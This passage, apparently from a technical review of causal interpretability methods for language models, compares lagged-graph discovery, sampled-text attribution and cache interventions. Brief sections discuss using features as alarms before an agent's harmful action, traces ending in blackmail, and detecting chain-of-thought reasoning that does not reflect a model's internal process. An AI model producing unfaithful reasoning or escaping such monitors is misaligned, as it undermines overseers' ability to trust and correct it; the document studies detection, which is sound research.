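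They then disabled heads in order of synergy, which changed the models' output more than disabling them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads also reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding noise to random heads. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. In Gemma3-12B, accuracy fell most when they removed the heads with the most synergy relative to redundancy, moderately when they removed random heads, and least when they removed the most redundant heads.

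These interventions show that the ranking picks out important heads, but not that one head influences another, because the researchers disabled groups of heads and measured the model's output rather than the activity of the other head in a pair. Much of the shared information could come from all the heads responding to the same text. The high-scoring heads are also mostly in the middle layers, so they may matter for other reasons related to their position. Comparing high-scoring and low-scoring heads within the same layer would be a fairer test. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) later called the synergistic core "causally necessary", which is reasonable for the heads but has not been established for the links between them.

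*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) uses the term differently, describing next-token prediction itself as a form of Granger inference. The work is theoretical and does not record or intervene on activations.

### Choosing which features to test

Recordings are still useful for deciding where to intervene. Suppose researchers want to know which of 5,000 features influence a later decision. Testing one feature with 100 rollouts in each of two conditions, at 2,000 tokens per rollout, takes 400,000 tokens, so testing all 5,000 would take 2 billion. If they use transfer entropy to pick the 50 most promising features, testing those would take 20 million.

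The shortlist will omit some real causes, such as the negation feature in the earlier example or a plan that stays constant throughout each trace. Researchers can test the shortlist by also intervening on 50 features chosen at random from those left out. If these affect the decision as often as the shortlisted ones, the ranking is no better than random selection. When two features A and B both matter and might form a chain, researchers can change A and measure B directly in the same rollouts, without running extra ones.

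Prediction can be enough for monitoring. A feature that reliably becomes active 50 tokens before an agent takes a harmful action would be a useful alarm even if it did not help cause the action. If it did not, switching it off would not prevent the action, so anyone who wanted to use the feature for control would first have to test its effect by intervention. Larger maps of influence built from recordings of many features would need the same kind of test before being used for control.

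## Learning a graph of lagged influences between features

Testing features in pairs often can't show which of several related features causes an effect. Researchers can instead fit one graph to all the features. Each node in the graph is a feature at one token, and each arrow has a lag, the number of tokens between the cause and its effect. Economists, climate scientists and ecologists have developed different methods for learning these graphs from data recorded over time. One research group has fitted a version of the economists' method to a language model's activations, but applying the other two methods to features is still largely a proposal.

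### Structural vector autoregression

A vector autoregression predicts the next value of every series from the recent values of all of them. The structural version also allows effects within a single step:

```
z_i(t) =  sum over lags τ and features j of  B(i,j,τ) · z_j(t−τ)
        + sum over other features j of       M(i,j) · z_j(t)
        + e_i(t)
```

Here z_i(t) is the activation of feature i at token t, B contains the lagged effects, M the same-step effects, and e_i is noise.

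Ignoring same-step effects can produce false lagged effects. Suppose F(t) = 0.8·F(t−1) + noise and G(t) = 0.5·F(t) + noise. A regression of G on past values alone gives F(t−1) a coefficient of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, although F affects G only within the same step.

Time order doesn't reveal the direction of a same-step effect. If all the noise is Gaussian, "F affects G" and "G affects F" can fit the data equally well. *Estimation of a Structural Vector Autoregression Model Using Non-Gaussianity* (Hyvärinen, Zhang et al., 2010) shows that non-Gaussian noise removes this ambiguity. If F affects G, what remains of G after subtracting F's contribution is independent of F, while fitting the effect in the wrong direction leaves a remainder of F that is uncorrelated with G but not independent of it. The method assumes that effects are linear, that same-step effects form no loops, that the coefficients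 stay constant, and that no common cause is missing from the data.

In a language model, effects within a single step run only from lower layers to higher ones, so the architecture determines the direction of any same-step influence between features at different layers. Two features at the same layer and token come from the same vector, so neither produces the other, and a same-step coefficient between them only describes how they occur together.

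### PCMCI

A credible causal analysis includes every variable that might be a common cause, but each added variable makes real links harder to detect. *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (Runge, Nowack and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with 468 months of climate data. Sea temperatures in the tropical Pacific affect air temperatures over British Columbia two months later. When the researchers added an irrelevant variable driven by the Pacific and conditioned on the whole past, they detected the link in only 53% of simulations. Adding six more irrelevant variables reduced this to 40%. Their method, PCMCI, detected the link more than 80% of the time.

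PCMCI works in two stages. The first makes a short list of possible causes for each variable. For a feature B at token t, the list starts with every feature at every lag up to a chosen maximum. PCMCI removes candidates that have no association with B(t), then those that become independent of B(t) given the strongest remaining candidate, then given the two strongest, and so on. The threshold is lenient, so the final list should contain the direct causes and a few false ones.

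The second stage, the momentary conditional independence (MCI) test, checks each possible link using both short lists:

```
Is A(t−τ) independent of B(t), given
    the short list for B(t), without A(t−τ) itself, and
    the short list for A(t−τ) ?
```

If the answer is no, the graph gets an arrow from A to B with lag τ. Conditioning on B's list removes links due to recorded common causes and intermediate steps. Conditioning on A's list accounts for A's own past, so two series don't appear linked just because both change slowly. The test can be a partial correlation, which assumes linear effects, or a more flexible measure that needs more data.

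*Complex Dynamics in Psychological Data* (2025), which applied a later version to psychological symptoms, lists four assumptions: there are no hidden common causes; the causal mechanisms stay the same over time; each variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything it doesn't affect; and every independence in the data reflects a missing arrow (faithfulness). Near-duplicate features, such as the three "digital" features in the earlier attribution graph, can violate faithfulness. When the first stage conditions on one of two near-duplicates, the other seems redundant, so it may discard both even if one is a real cause. Researchers would need to merge such features before the analysis.

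The original PCMCI finds only lagged links. *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets* (Runge, 2020) introduces PCMCI+, which also finds links within the same time step. It first connects every pair of variables within a step and removes the links that fail the tests. It then uses earlier steps to determine the direction of some remaining links, though others may stay undirected. Suppose A(t−1) affects A(t), and A(t) has an undirected link to B(t). If A(t−1) and B(t) are independent until we condition on A(t), then B(t) must affect A(t). If they become independent only after we condition on A(t), then A(t) affects B(t).

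In simulations with five strongly autocorrelated variables and 500 time steps, PCMCI+ found 66% of the lagged links and 87% of the same-step links, with false-positive rates below 1%. In October 2026, Runge corrected an error that could make the first stage of PCMCI+ stop too early. The correction, included in version 6.0 of the Tigramite software, hardly changed average accuracy, but with 20 strongly autocorrelated variables it changed the final graph in up to 59% of the simulated data sets. Individual arrows can therefore depend on small details of the procedure.

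*High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders* (Gerhardus and Runge, 2020) introduced LPCMCI, a method that allows hidden common causes. In its graphs, a two-headed arrow between A and B means that neither affects the other and that something unrecorded affects both. The method seems well suited to language models, but its results are harder to interpret. Changing the maximum lag can change the true graph, so researchers have to treat that lag as part of their question. The method also assumes that the data weren't selected based on something the variables affect, which rules out studying only traces that ended in blackmail, for example.

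*Observational and Interventional Causal Learning for Regret-Minimizing Control* (2022) notes that LPCMCI often can't narrow the possibilities to one graph, even with unlimited data. *Causal discovery for time series with latent confounders* (Reiser, 2022) found that LPCMCI did much better than random guessing but was far from optimal. It was worst at finding links between different variables across time, which are the links needed here.

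### Convergent cross mapping

Sugihara, May and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems*, start from a different idea. In a largely deterministic system, an effect carries a record of its causes. A fish population's history, for example, may reveal past water temperatures. If A affects B, it should therefore be possible to estimate A from B's history:

1. Describe each moment by B's last few values.
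2. Find other moments at which B had a similar recent history.
3. Estimate A as a weighted average of its values at those moments.
4. Compare the estimates with A's true values, then repeat with longer stretches of data.

In convergent cross mapping, if estimates of A from B improve with more data and then level off, this is evidence that A affects B. The direction can be confusing because the effect is used to estimate the cause. *Distinguishing time-delayed causal interactions using convergent cross mapping* (Ye, Deyle and colleagues, 2015) extended the method to consider time lags explicitly.

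The method relies on the system repeatedly returning to similar states, which together form an attractor. Generated text suits the method poorly. A trace runs from a prompt to an answer, usually in at most a few thousand tokens, and may never return to a similar state. Sampling adds randomness at every token, so similar histories can lead to very different continuations. The prompt also drives all the features at once, so two features may predict each other even if neither influences the other.

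Sparse features are also a problem. If a feature is active at one token in a hundred, independently each time, about 95% of its five-token histories are all zeros. These histories are identical, so the method can't use them to identify which moments are similar. Combining traces from many prompts provides more data but mixes systems with different external inputs.

### A lagged graph for Pythia-160M

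Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, fitted a structural vector autoregression to a language model. They learned the features and the links between them together. If x(t) is the activation vector at one layer, the model is

```
x(t) = g( z(t) ),  where g is linear and z follows the equation above

loss = error in reconstructing x
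     + α × average size of the noise terms e
     + β × total size of the coefficients in B and M
```

The penalty on B and M favours graphs with few links. Song and colleagues also prove that, under four conditions, enough data would determine the features (except for their order and scale) and the graph. These conditions are:

- The feature values have a smooth probability density that is positive everywhere.
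- Past values vary enough, and change the distribution of later ones in enough different ways.
- The network is sparse, so that no feature has a neighbour linked to all its other neighbours.
- Two features linked within the same step don't have exactly the same lagged causes.

The proof also requires choosing, among the networks that match the data, the one with the fewest links.

On synthetic data with up to 1,024 variables, the recovered variables had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. Earlier methods with similar guarantees ran out of memory at around 200 variables or fewer. However, the synthetic data came from the same linear equations. Real activations violate the first condition, because texts of a given length can produce only finitely many of them. The researchers also used a filter that sets all but the most active features to zero. The linear model may still be a useful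 approximation, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it finds the right features or links in a real language model.

For the main experiment, the researchers ran the small open model Pythia-160M on 50 million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. They learned 3,072 features with lags of up to 20 tokens, then took the largest coefficient across the lags for each pair of features. One link went from a feature for "appeals" to a feature for "affirmed". In American legal texts, "affirmed" often follows "appeals" because appeal courts affirm the decisions of lower courts. Other links went from nationality adjectives to the nouns they describe, and from official words such as "senate" to formal verbs such as "deny".

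To measure how well the method recovered known patterns, the researchers chose pairs of features that should be linked in legal, XML and email texts. They divided each pair's coefficient by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. The baseline learned ordinary sparse features, then fitted a regression between them.

| Type of text | Song and colleagues | Ordinary features plus regression |
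|---|---|---|
| Legal | 19.95 | 0.54 |
| XML | 8.63 | 0.94 |
| Email | 2.66 | 0.74 |

An appendix gives slightly different figures, 20.02 for the method and 2.39 for the baseline.

These scores partly reflect the penalty on B. If 0.25% of the coefficients survived the penalty with the same value and the rest were zero, every surviving link would score about 20, whether or not it was correct. The researchers don't mention such a penalty in describing the baseline regression, so the comparison may largely reflect which method produces more zeros. The email score would also be too low to find this link by searching. If all 9.4 million entries in the combined matrix were Gaussian noise, about 37,000 would exceed 2.66.

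The meaning of some features is also uncertain. In different examples, Song and colleagues interpret feature 2592 as a location in court documents, as "decision" and "observance", and as "research", "magazine" or "module". If one feature responds to all of these, an arrow to it doesn't have a single clear meaning.

### The model or the order of words

Even a well-measured link from "appeals" to "affirmed" might show only that one word tends to follow the other in the corpus. The model was reading text that other people had written, so its activations could not change which words came next. The features also came from a single layer, and a feature can influence later tokens through the cache only at higher layers. Switching off a feature at that layer on "appeals" would therefore not change any activation at the same layer on "affirmed", so the direct causal effect that the arrow seems to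 describe is zero.

The arrow could still reflect a real process. An earlier layer might detect "appeals" and pass this information to later positions, where it helps activate the "affirmed" feature. But Song and colleagues also report that strongly linked features tend to be active in very similar contexts, as we would expect if the "appeals" and "affirmed" features both simply respond to legal writing.

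A first check that needs little compute would be to block attention between positions, so that the network processes each token separately, and fit the same equations to the resulting activations. If the link is just as strong, it doesn't depend on the model moving information between positions. A weaker link would suggest that context matters, but not that "appeals" itself is responsible.

The decisive test is to suppress the representation of "appeals" at a lower layer, which researchers do in two ways. First, they keep the text fixed and measure the "affirmed" feature when the model reaches the word "affirmed". Second, they end the passage just before "affirmed", generate continuations with and without the suppression, and count how often the "affirmed" feature becomes active. They repeat both tests, suppressing an unrelated feature of similar strength instead.

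| Result, compared with the unrelated feature | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| No difference in either version | The link reflects the order of words in the corpus |
| Difference with fixed text | Later positions use information from "appeals" through the cache |
| Difference only in generated text | "Appeals" affects which words the model writes |

The outcome could well be positive, since a model trained on legal text would plausibly learn this pattern. But the fitted coefficient alone is not evidence that the model learned it.

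### Causal Concept Graphs

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz do report an intervention score in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026). They used GPT-2 Medium, an old 355-million-parameter model, and 300 examples from each of three question sets. For each example, they averaged the layer-12 activations over the whole text and converted the average into 256 features, of which 13 were active. They then fitted a linear graph without loops to the 64 features most often active. Averaging removes all information about order, so the graph contains no lags and doesn't show how one step of reasoning leads to another.

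The score compares 20 features that have many outgoing arrows with 20 chosen at random:

```
effect of feature i  =  average over arrows i → j of  | c_i · W(i,j) |
score                =  average over 20 pairs of
                        min( effect of well-connected feature / effect of random feature, 10 )
```

Here c_i is the activation of feature i, and W(i,j) is the weight of its arrow to feature j. A small minimum value prevents division by zero. The average score was 5.65, compared with 3.38 and 2.48 for two other ways of choosing features and 1.03 for choosing them at random.

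The intervention happens only inside the fitted graph. It sets c_i to zero, which changes the graph's prediction for j by c_i · W(i,j), but it doesn't involve running GPT-2 with the feature switched off. A high score therefore shows that features with many arrows tend to have large effects as calculated from those same arrows, and it would be just as high if every arrow reflected only a correlation.

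Many of the random features have no outgoing arrows, so their effect is zero and the ratio reaches its maximum of 10. If this happened in half of the pairs, and the two features had equal effects in the other half, the score would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, close to the reported result. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge the problem, describe their score as a lower bound, and suggest choosing random features only from those with outgoing arrows. But this would probably lower the score, because the ratios it would replace are already at the maximum.

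### How a lagged graph can go wrong

Autocorrelation, the tendency of a series to stay close to its previous value, makes unrelated features look linked. A feature for the topic of a paragraph, for example, may change very slowly. If two unrelated series each keep 95% of their value from one token to the next, 500 tokens give about as much evidence about their correlation as 26 independent observations. The false links usually appear in a group at neighbouring lags, often in both directions. Real links can also appear at the wrong lag. In one of Runge's examples, an older algorithm missed a true link at lag 1 and reported a false one at lag 2. Researchers can check for false links by repeating the analysis with each feature taken from a different trace. At a threshold of 1%, about 1% of the tests between different features should then report a link.

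The influence of one feature on another can also change with position in the trace. A feature for a number might activate a calculation feature while the model works out an answer and suppress it while the model checks that answer. If the coefficients are 0.5 and −0.5 over equally long stretches, a single fit to the whole trace may estimate a coefficient close to zero. A graph that misses such changes predicts some parts of a trace much worse than others. Fitting the beginning, middle and end separately would reveal the change, as long as each part contains enough data.

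Fixed lags describe relations between words poorly, since attention finds earlier words mainly by their content. "Affirmed" might come five tokens after "appeals" in one document and eighty in another. The fit then spreads one relation over many lags, giving each a small coefficient, or misses it if the distance exceeds the maximum lag. Song and colleagues saw this spreading in the link from nationality adjectives to nouns. When they extended the maximum lag to 100, they found more relations, such as "seek" to "opportunity". Taking the largest coefficient across lags helps recover spread-out relations, but it also inflates noise, because the largest of 20 independent noise values averages 1.9 standard deviations above zero. A better variable might be whether the earlier feature has been active at any point since the sentence began.

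Averaging tokens into sentences shortens the series and makes the lags more uniform. But a cause and effect in the same sentence get the same time stamp, so their order is lost. The lagged link between them becomes a same-step link, and its apparent direction may change. Researchers should repeat the analysis with single tokens, short phrases and sentences, and distrust any link whose direction depends on the choice.

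Cancelling effects are harder to notice because the data may show no link. In an example from Runge's correction, each unit increase in variable 3 raises variable 1 by 0.25 through an intermediate variable. Variable 2 raises variable 3 but lowers variable 1. Variable 3's effect contributes +0.75 to the covariance between variables 3 and 1, and variable 2's influence contributes −0.75, so the covariance is exactly zero and the first stage of the search discards variable 3. Sometimes a link appears once the analysis includes the opposing variable. Otherwise, only an intervention on variable 3 would reveal its effect.

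The number of possible links grows with the square of the number of features. With 3,072 features and 20 lags, there are 3,072² × 20, or about 189 million, lagged coefficients. Testing each at the 1% level would produce about 1.9 million false links if none were real. A Bonferroni correction would require a coefficient to be more than six standard errors from zero. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false links among those reported. Neither method helps if autocorrelation has made the individual tests unreliable. Rare features are a problem even with 50 million tokens, because two unrelated features that are each active at one token in a thousand will occur together at a given lag only about 50 times.

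### Fitting a graph that researchers can test

Researchers can avoid much of this by starting with a few variables chosen for a specific question. *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (Ding, Fan et al., 2026) reduces each generated answer to seven series of probe scores, with one score per token. The series track activities such as retrieving knowledge, committing to an answer and checking it. The paper uses them to compare the timing of successful and failed answers, not to learn a lagged graph, but a graph of seven series with 20 lags would have only 980 lagged coefficients. However, the series would contain probe errors, and PCMCI+ assumes that there are no measurement errors.

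The next step is to sample several hundred traces independently from the same prompt and keep all of them, whatever their answers. Using one prompt prevents differences between prompts from creating links between features. Researchers should repeat the analysis on other prompts to see which links are specific to one question. They should record possible causes at lower layers than their effects, to allow for influence through the cache.

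Researchers can fit the graph to most of the traces and use it to predict features in the rest. Whole traces have to be held out, because neighbouring tokens are too similar to count as separate evidence. A suitable baseline would predict the target feature from its own past, the current token and the position in the trace. If the lagged links don't improve on the baseline's predictions, there is little reason to test those links further.

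A graph can predict well even if its arrows aren't causal. To test each remaining arrow, researchers can suppress the source feature, keep the text fixed, and measure the target at the predicted lag. This takes one extra forward pass per trace, so testing hundreds of arrows is practical. For the strongest arrows, they can then regenerate the text to include effects that pass through sampled tokens. For comparison, they can run the same tests on pairs without an arrow, matched for how often their features are active. If suppressing the source changes the target just as much in those pairs, the graph describes which features tend to follow others, but not which ones influence them.

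## Following a circuit's effect through sampled text

Suppressing a feature while keeping the text fixed misses any effect the feature has on which words the model writes. In some cases this is the whole effect. Suppose a feature with activation z influences whether the model writes a certain intermediate token, such as the "Wait" that begins a check, and affects the answer in no other way:

```
P( token appears )  =  sigmoid(2z),   where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
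P( right answer )   =  0.9 if the token appears,  0.2 if it does not
```

Averaging over the token gives the overall chance of a right answer, J(z) = 0.2 + 0.7 × sigmoid(2z). At z = 0, the token appears half the time and J is 0.55. The gradient of J there, the rate at which J changes with z, is 0.7 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35.

An attribution graph for the answer treats the sampled token as given. The chance of a right answer is then 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the token, and does not change with z, so its gradient with respect to z is zero. Ordinary gradient methods work backwards through the network's arithmetic and stop at the random draw that turned probabilities into a token.

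### Changing a feature and regenerating

The simplest way to recover the missing effect is to change the feature, regenerate the text and compare the outcomes. Raising z from 0 to 1 raises J from 0.55 to 0.82. With 100 rollouts in each condition, the standard error of this 0.27 difference would be about 0.06.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, ran this kind of test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. They used a gradient method, explained below, to choose features that seemed important for reaching right answers. Setting those features to zero while the model wrote its solutions reduced its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 63.0% to 28.8%. Zeroing randomly chosen features reduced it only to 59.8%. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, zeroing the chosen features lowered the score from 12.1 to 10.8,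 a smaller drop than the random choice caused, which was to 9.8. The chosen features matter for mathematics, though a stricter control would have disabled other features that are equally active on mathematical text.

The features stayed off at every token, so the result combines their effects on the early text with their effects on each later step. To learn what a feature does at one point, researchers have to switch the intervention off afterward. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested how long the effect of such a brief change lasts. They added a chosen direction to the activations, starting at the last token of the prompt, and stopped after one token or five. In models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, this often achieved much of the effect of steering every token and reduced accuracy less. It even influenced whether the model boxed its final answer or wrote it in plain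 text, although the answer came after the written reasoning. Similarly, *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) found that a single edit to the cache after the prompt could induce different styles of reasoning, although some were easier to induce than others.

Zhu and Zhu point out that their experiments do not show how the effect lasted. The altered activations may have stayed in the cache and influenced the later text directly, or they may have changed the first few words, which then influenced the rest.

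Regenerating text takes a lot of compute when there are many candidate features, because each feature needs its own rollouts. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates part of the search by training a second network to choose which feature to strengthen at each token. The paper then identifies the tokens where the choice of feature flips the outcome.

### Estimating the gradient from samples

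Reinforcement learning has long had a way to compute gradients through random choices, called the score-function or policy-gradient method. Write R for the outcome of a rollout, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

```
dJ/dz  =  average over rollouts of
             R × sum over tokens t of  d/dz log p( token t | text before, z )
```

The formula works because the derivative of a probability p equals p times the derivative of log p. The derivative of an average over texts is therefore another average over texts, which researchers can estimate by sampling. They don't need to differentiate through the sampling step or the grading of the answer.

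In the example at z = 0, the derivative of the log-probability, called the score, is +1 if the token appears and −1 if it doesn't:

```
token appears           0.5 × 0.9 × (+1)  =  +0.45
token does not appear   0.5 × 0.2 × (−1)  =  −0.10
total                                        +0.35
```

One set of rollouts gives this estimate for every feature at once, but the estimates are noisy. With 100 rollouts, the estimate of 0.35 has a standard error of 0.065. Subtracting the average outcome, 0.55, from R reduces the standard error to 0.035 without changing the estimate's expected value, because the score averages zero.

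The noise also grows with the length of the text. Suppose z influences 1,000 other tokens just as strongly, but none of them affects the answer. Each adds a random +1 or −1 to the sum, so getting a standard error of 0.035 would now take about 200,000 rollouts. Changing z and regenerating doesn't have this problem, because each rollout still counts only as right or wrong.

A gradient also describes only very small changes. Switching the feature off lowers the chance of a right answer by 0.27, but the gradient of J at z = 1 is 0.147, which gives an estimate of only about 0.15. The estimate is too low because the gradient gets steeper as z decreases. Integrated gradients correct for this by averaging the gradient at many points between the two values of z. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) used the technique in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* to find circuits within a single forward pass.

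Integrated Policy Gradient, the method Li and colleagues used to choose their features, combines the two ideas. In simplified form, the importance of component i, which can be a neuron or a feature, is

```
sum over tokens t of   h(t,i) × average over k = 1, ..., 10 of
      mean over traces of [ A × d/dh(t,i) log p( token t | text before,

activations scaled by k/10 ) ]
```

where h(t,i) is the component's activation at token t. A is the advantage, which is the trace's reward minus the average for a group of traces on the same question, divided by the group's standard deviation. The groups contained three or five traces, and scoring the 1.5-billion-parameter model took two hours on one graphics processor.

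To check the scores, the researchers disabled random groups of neurons during generation and noted which groups reduced accuracy most when disabled. They then compared the neurons in those groups with each method's top 5%.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, about 550 tokens per solution | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, about 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Policy Gradient | 0.305 | 0.246 |
| Ordinary integrated gradients | 0.091 | 0.066 |
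| Random choice | 0.064 | 0.064 |

Taking the outcome into account clearly helps, since ordinary integrated gradients did little better than chance. But about 70% of the neurons the new method chose were not in the reference set. Part of the disagreement may come from the reference set, because disabling neurons in random groups is a crude way to find the important ones.

The formula also leaves out one of the two routes, a feature's influence on later tokens through the cache, because it differentiates each token's log-probability only with respect to activations at that token's own step. It counts only a feature's influence on the token chosen at that step and on whatever follows from that token. For the "rabbit" features on the line break of the couplet, it would count only their influence on the first word of the second line, although their main effect came later. A complete version would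 also differentiate the log-probabilities of all later tokens with respect to each step's activations.

The average over the path equals the true change in J only if researchers also sample new traces at each point on the path. If they reuse traces sampled at z = 1 and subtract the average outcome, every point in the example gives 0.147, so integrating along the path is no better than using a single point.

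Li and colleagues scored neurons and features, but not the edges between them. Using the same gradient in Hanna and colleagues' method would give a circuit whose edges reflect effects on the final answer, but this is still a proposal.

### Passing importance back through the written tokens

Another approach keeps the original text and divides credit for the answer among the tokens before it. Usually, too little of the credit reaches the prompt tokens that the model's reasoning relied on. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B find several facts in a long prompt, with and without written reasoning, and used an existing method to score how much each token contributed to the answer. When the model reasoned first, over 90% of the credit went to its own reasoning. The share of essential prompt tokens that ranked in the top tenth fell from 26% without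 reasoning to 9% with it.

Their method, FlashTrace, passes the credit back again. The first pass scores every token for its contribution to the answer. The second takes the reasoning tokens as its target, weighted by their scores from the first pass, and asks what contributed to them. If the first pass gives 10% of the credit to the prompt and 90% to the reasoning, and the second gives 40% to the prompt, then

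```
credit for the prompt  =  0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40  =  0.46
```

Each pass measures how much the target's activation vectors would shrink without a given token's contribution. Through attention, a token contributes the same vector to every target position, multiplied by the attention it receives from that position. FlashTrace therefore adds up the attention weights first and processes each vector once, however many target tokens there are. For 5,000 generated tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while the fastest competing method took more than 38 minutes.

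FlashTrace did best where information passed through several steps. On four versions of a task that required following chains of variable assignments, it ranked 51% to 76% of the essential prompt tokens in the top tenth, while no other method exceeded 26%. On a retrieval task with eight items to find, its figure was only 7.5%. Pan and colleagues also removed the highest-scoring prompt tokens and measured how quickly the original output became less probable. A lower score means a faster drop. FlashTrace scored 0.348 on mathematics problems, barely better than the best alternative's 0.354. On questions that required combining several facts, it scored 0.128. Tracing every reasoning token separately gave a slightly better 0.116 but took 11.2 seconds, compared with 0.72 for FlashTrace.

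These experiments used a single backward step through the reasoning, which may miss evidence that reaches the answer by many weak paths. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, add up all the paths in models that reason about images. If W holds the direct contributions between tokens and γ reduces the weight of longer paths, the total is

```
γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + ...  =  (I − γW)⁻¹ − I
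```

which is the sum that attribution graphs use for influence, with a discount for length. In one example, the important evidence was an officer's cap. Direct attribution ranked it 164th of 176 image patches, the strongest single path ranked it 51st, and all paths together ranked it second. On one benchmark, removing the patches their method ranked highest gave a score of 0.352, compared with 0.394 for FlashTrace. The method also subtracts what all image patches have in common, so part of this gain may not come from the extra paths.

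Both methods trace credit only through the text the model wrote, not through other tokens it could have sampled, so they can't recover the 0.35 in the opening example. A high score means the model used a prompt token, but it doesn't measure how often the answer would change without that token. The methods are most useful for finding which part of a long prompt to change before regenerating.

### Comparing circuits with the written reasoning

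Researchers can also trace circuits at selected points in a chain of thought and check whether they fit what the model wrote. CIE-Scorer, the method in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, does this in four steps:

1. In each sentence, discard the tokens about which the model was most certain.
2. Replace each remaining token with an alternative, regenerate the rest of the sentence, and measure how much the sentence's meaning and the model's next predictions change. Keep the tokens that matter most.
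3. Build an attribution graph for those tokens, and use a trained network to compress it into one vector per sentence.
4. Link the sentences into two networks, one based on the circuit vectors and one on the model's average activations while reading each sentence. Measure the distance between them, and label the reasoning unfaithful if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The tests used reasoning traces from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The table gives the percentage of traces each method classified correctly.

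| Data set | CIE-Scorer | Circuits at every token | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA (logic) | 69.0 | out of memory | 52.9 |
| TruthfulQA (facts) | 78.0 | 68.0 | 61.1 |
| AQuA (mathematics) | 77.0 | 63.0 | 73.7 |
| HLE (biology) | 78.0 | out of memory | 70.2 |

Selecting which tokens to trace reduced the number traced by 62% to 69% and peak memory by about half. Choosing them by uncertainty alone reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA to 70%, and by regeneration alone to 68%.

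These figures measure agreement with labels that people assigned by looking for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as reasoning that seems to justify an answer chosen in advance. Nobody knows the true internal process for these traces. The method also learned from such labels, so the distance may reflect anything in the circuits that goes with suspicious-looking text. Its limited transfer between subjects is consistent with this, because a general measure of mismatch between circuits and text should transfer better. When training or testing involved the mathematics questions, the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was mostly less than half the score from training on the target data set.

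The method regenerates text only to help select tokens, and it stops at the end of the sentence. It can show which traces are worth examining more closely, but not whether a circuit in one sentence changed the outcome.

### Separating the text from the cache

To find out how a brief intervention lasts, as Zhu and Zhu could not, researchers can combine the text from one run with the cache from another. Suppose the intervention strengthens a feature while the model writes one sentence. There are four arms:

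| Text of the sentence | Cache for the sentence | When the intervention is on |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Clean | Never |
| Altered | Clean | While the model writes the sentence, but not when an unaltered copy rereads it |
| Original | Altered | While the model rereads the finished sentence |
| Altered | Altered | While the model writes the sentence |

In every arm, the intervention is off for the rest of the answer, because otherwise it would also affect each later token directly. The intervention has to start one token before the sentence, because the forward pass at that position produces the sentence's first token. The clean cache must replace the values at that position too.

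Suppose the answer is right in 50% of rollouts in the first arm, 62% in the second, 55% in the third and 70% in the fourth. The total effect is 20 percentage points, of which 12 pass through the text alone and 5 through the cache alone. The other 3 appear only when both change. This split is measured at the end of the sentence. If the altered cache then changes a later word, that word passes the effect on through the text.

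Berg and Kaiser (2026) used a version of this design in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* to study whether steering a model towards positive or negative emotional content affects its later choices. The model wrote six times about each of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They steered it only during the turns about one zone, then switched the steering off and asked which zone it would continue in.

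In OLMo-2-32B, steering affected the model's choice through both the text and the cache. Positive steering produced more cheerful descriptions, and the model still favoured that zone when it reread them without steering. Keeping the steered cache strengthened the preference. The researchers then steered the model only while it reread descriptions written without steering. The words were identical in every condition, but more positive steering still made the model more likely to choose the zone. Random directions of the same size had much smaller effects, so the result doesn't come merely from pairing ordinary text with an unusual cache. Five of the seven models they tested showed a robust effect through the cache.

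The experiment measures a single choice after strong steering over several whole turns. It doesn't show how much a naturally active feature at one step of a chain of thought influences the answer by each route. Using all four arms to measure that is still a proposal.

*MEMENTO* (2026) gives evidence about the cache without any steering. Its models summarise each block of their reasoning and then continue without access to it. Normally, the model computes the cached values for a summary while it can still read the block. When the researchers recomputed those values from the prompt and the summaries alone, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, although the summaries' wording did not change. The cache therefore contained useful information that the summaries lacked. But these models had trained with the richer cache, and an ordinary model that can still read its whole chain of thought may depend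 less on the cache.

### Small changes in long texts

A small change to a feature may alter one word, which alters the next sentence, and so on until the changed run has little in common with the original. If generation is this chaotic, perhaps no method can attribute an answer to a feature that was active thousands of tokens earlier.

The doubt is justified for a single run, but the average outcome can still respond predictably. In the opening example, each run either contains the token or doesn't, yet J rises smoothly with z. J also changes smoothly for longer texts under ordinary sampling, because it is the total probability of all the texts that end in a right answer, and each of those probabilities changes smoothly with z. Greedy decoding doesn't average over texts, so the answer to a single question stays the same as z changes and then suddenly jumps.

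J can vary smoothly with z and still be very steep. Its gradient can't exceed the standard deviation of the outcome, which is at most 0.5, times the standard deviation of the summed scores. For 1,000 tokens whose scores each have a standard deviation of 1, the limit is 0.5 × √1,000, or about 16. At that slope, changing z by 0.06 would turn a wrong answer into a right one. This would require nearly every token to push the outcome the same way, so real gradients are probably far smaller. Still, a gradient may hold only over a tiny range of z in a long text, so regenerating the text is the safer way to test a substantial change.

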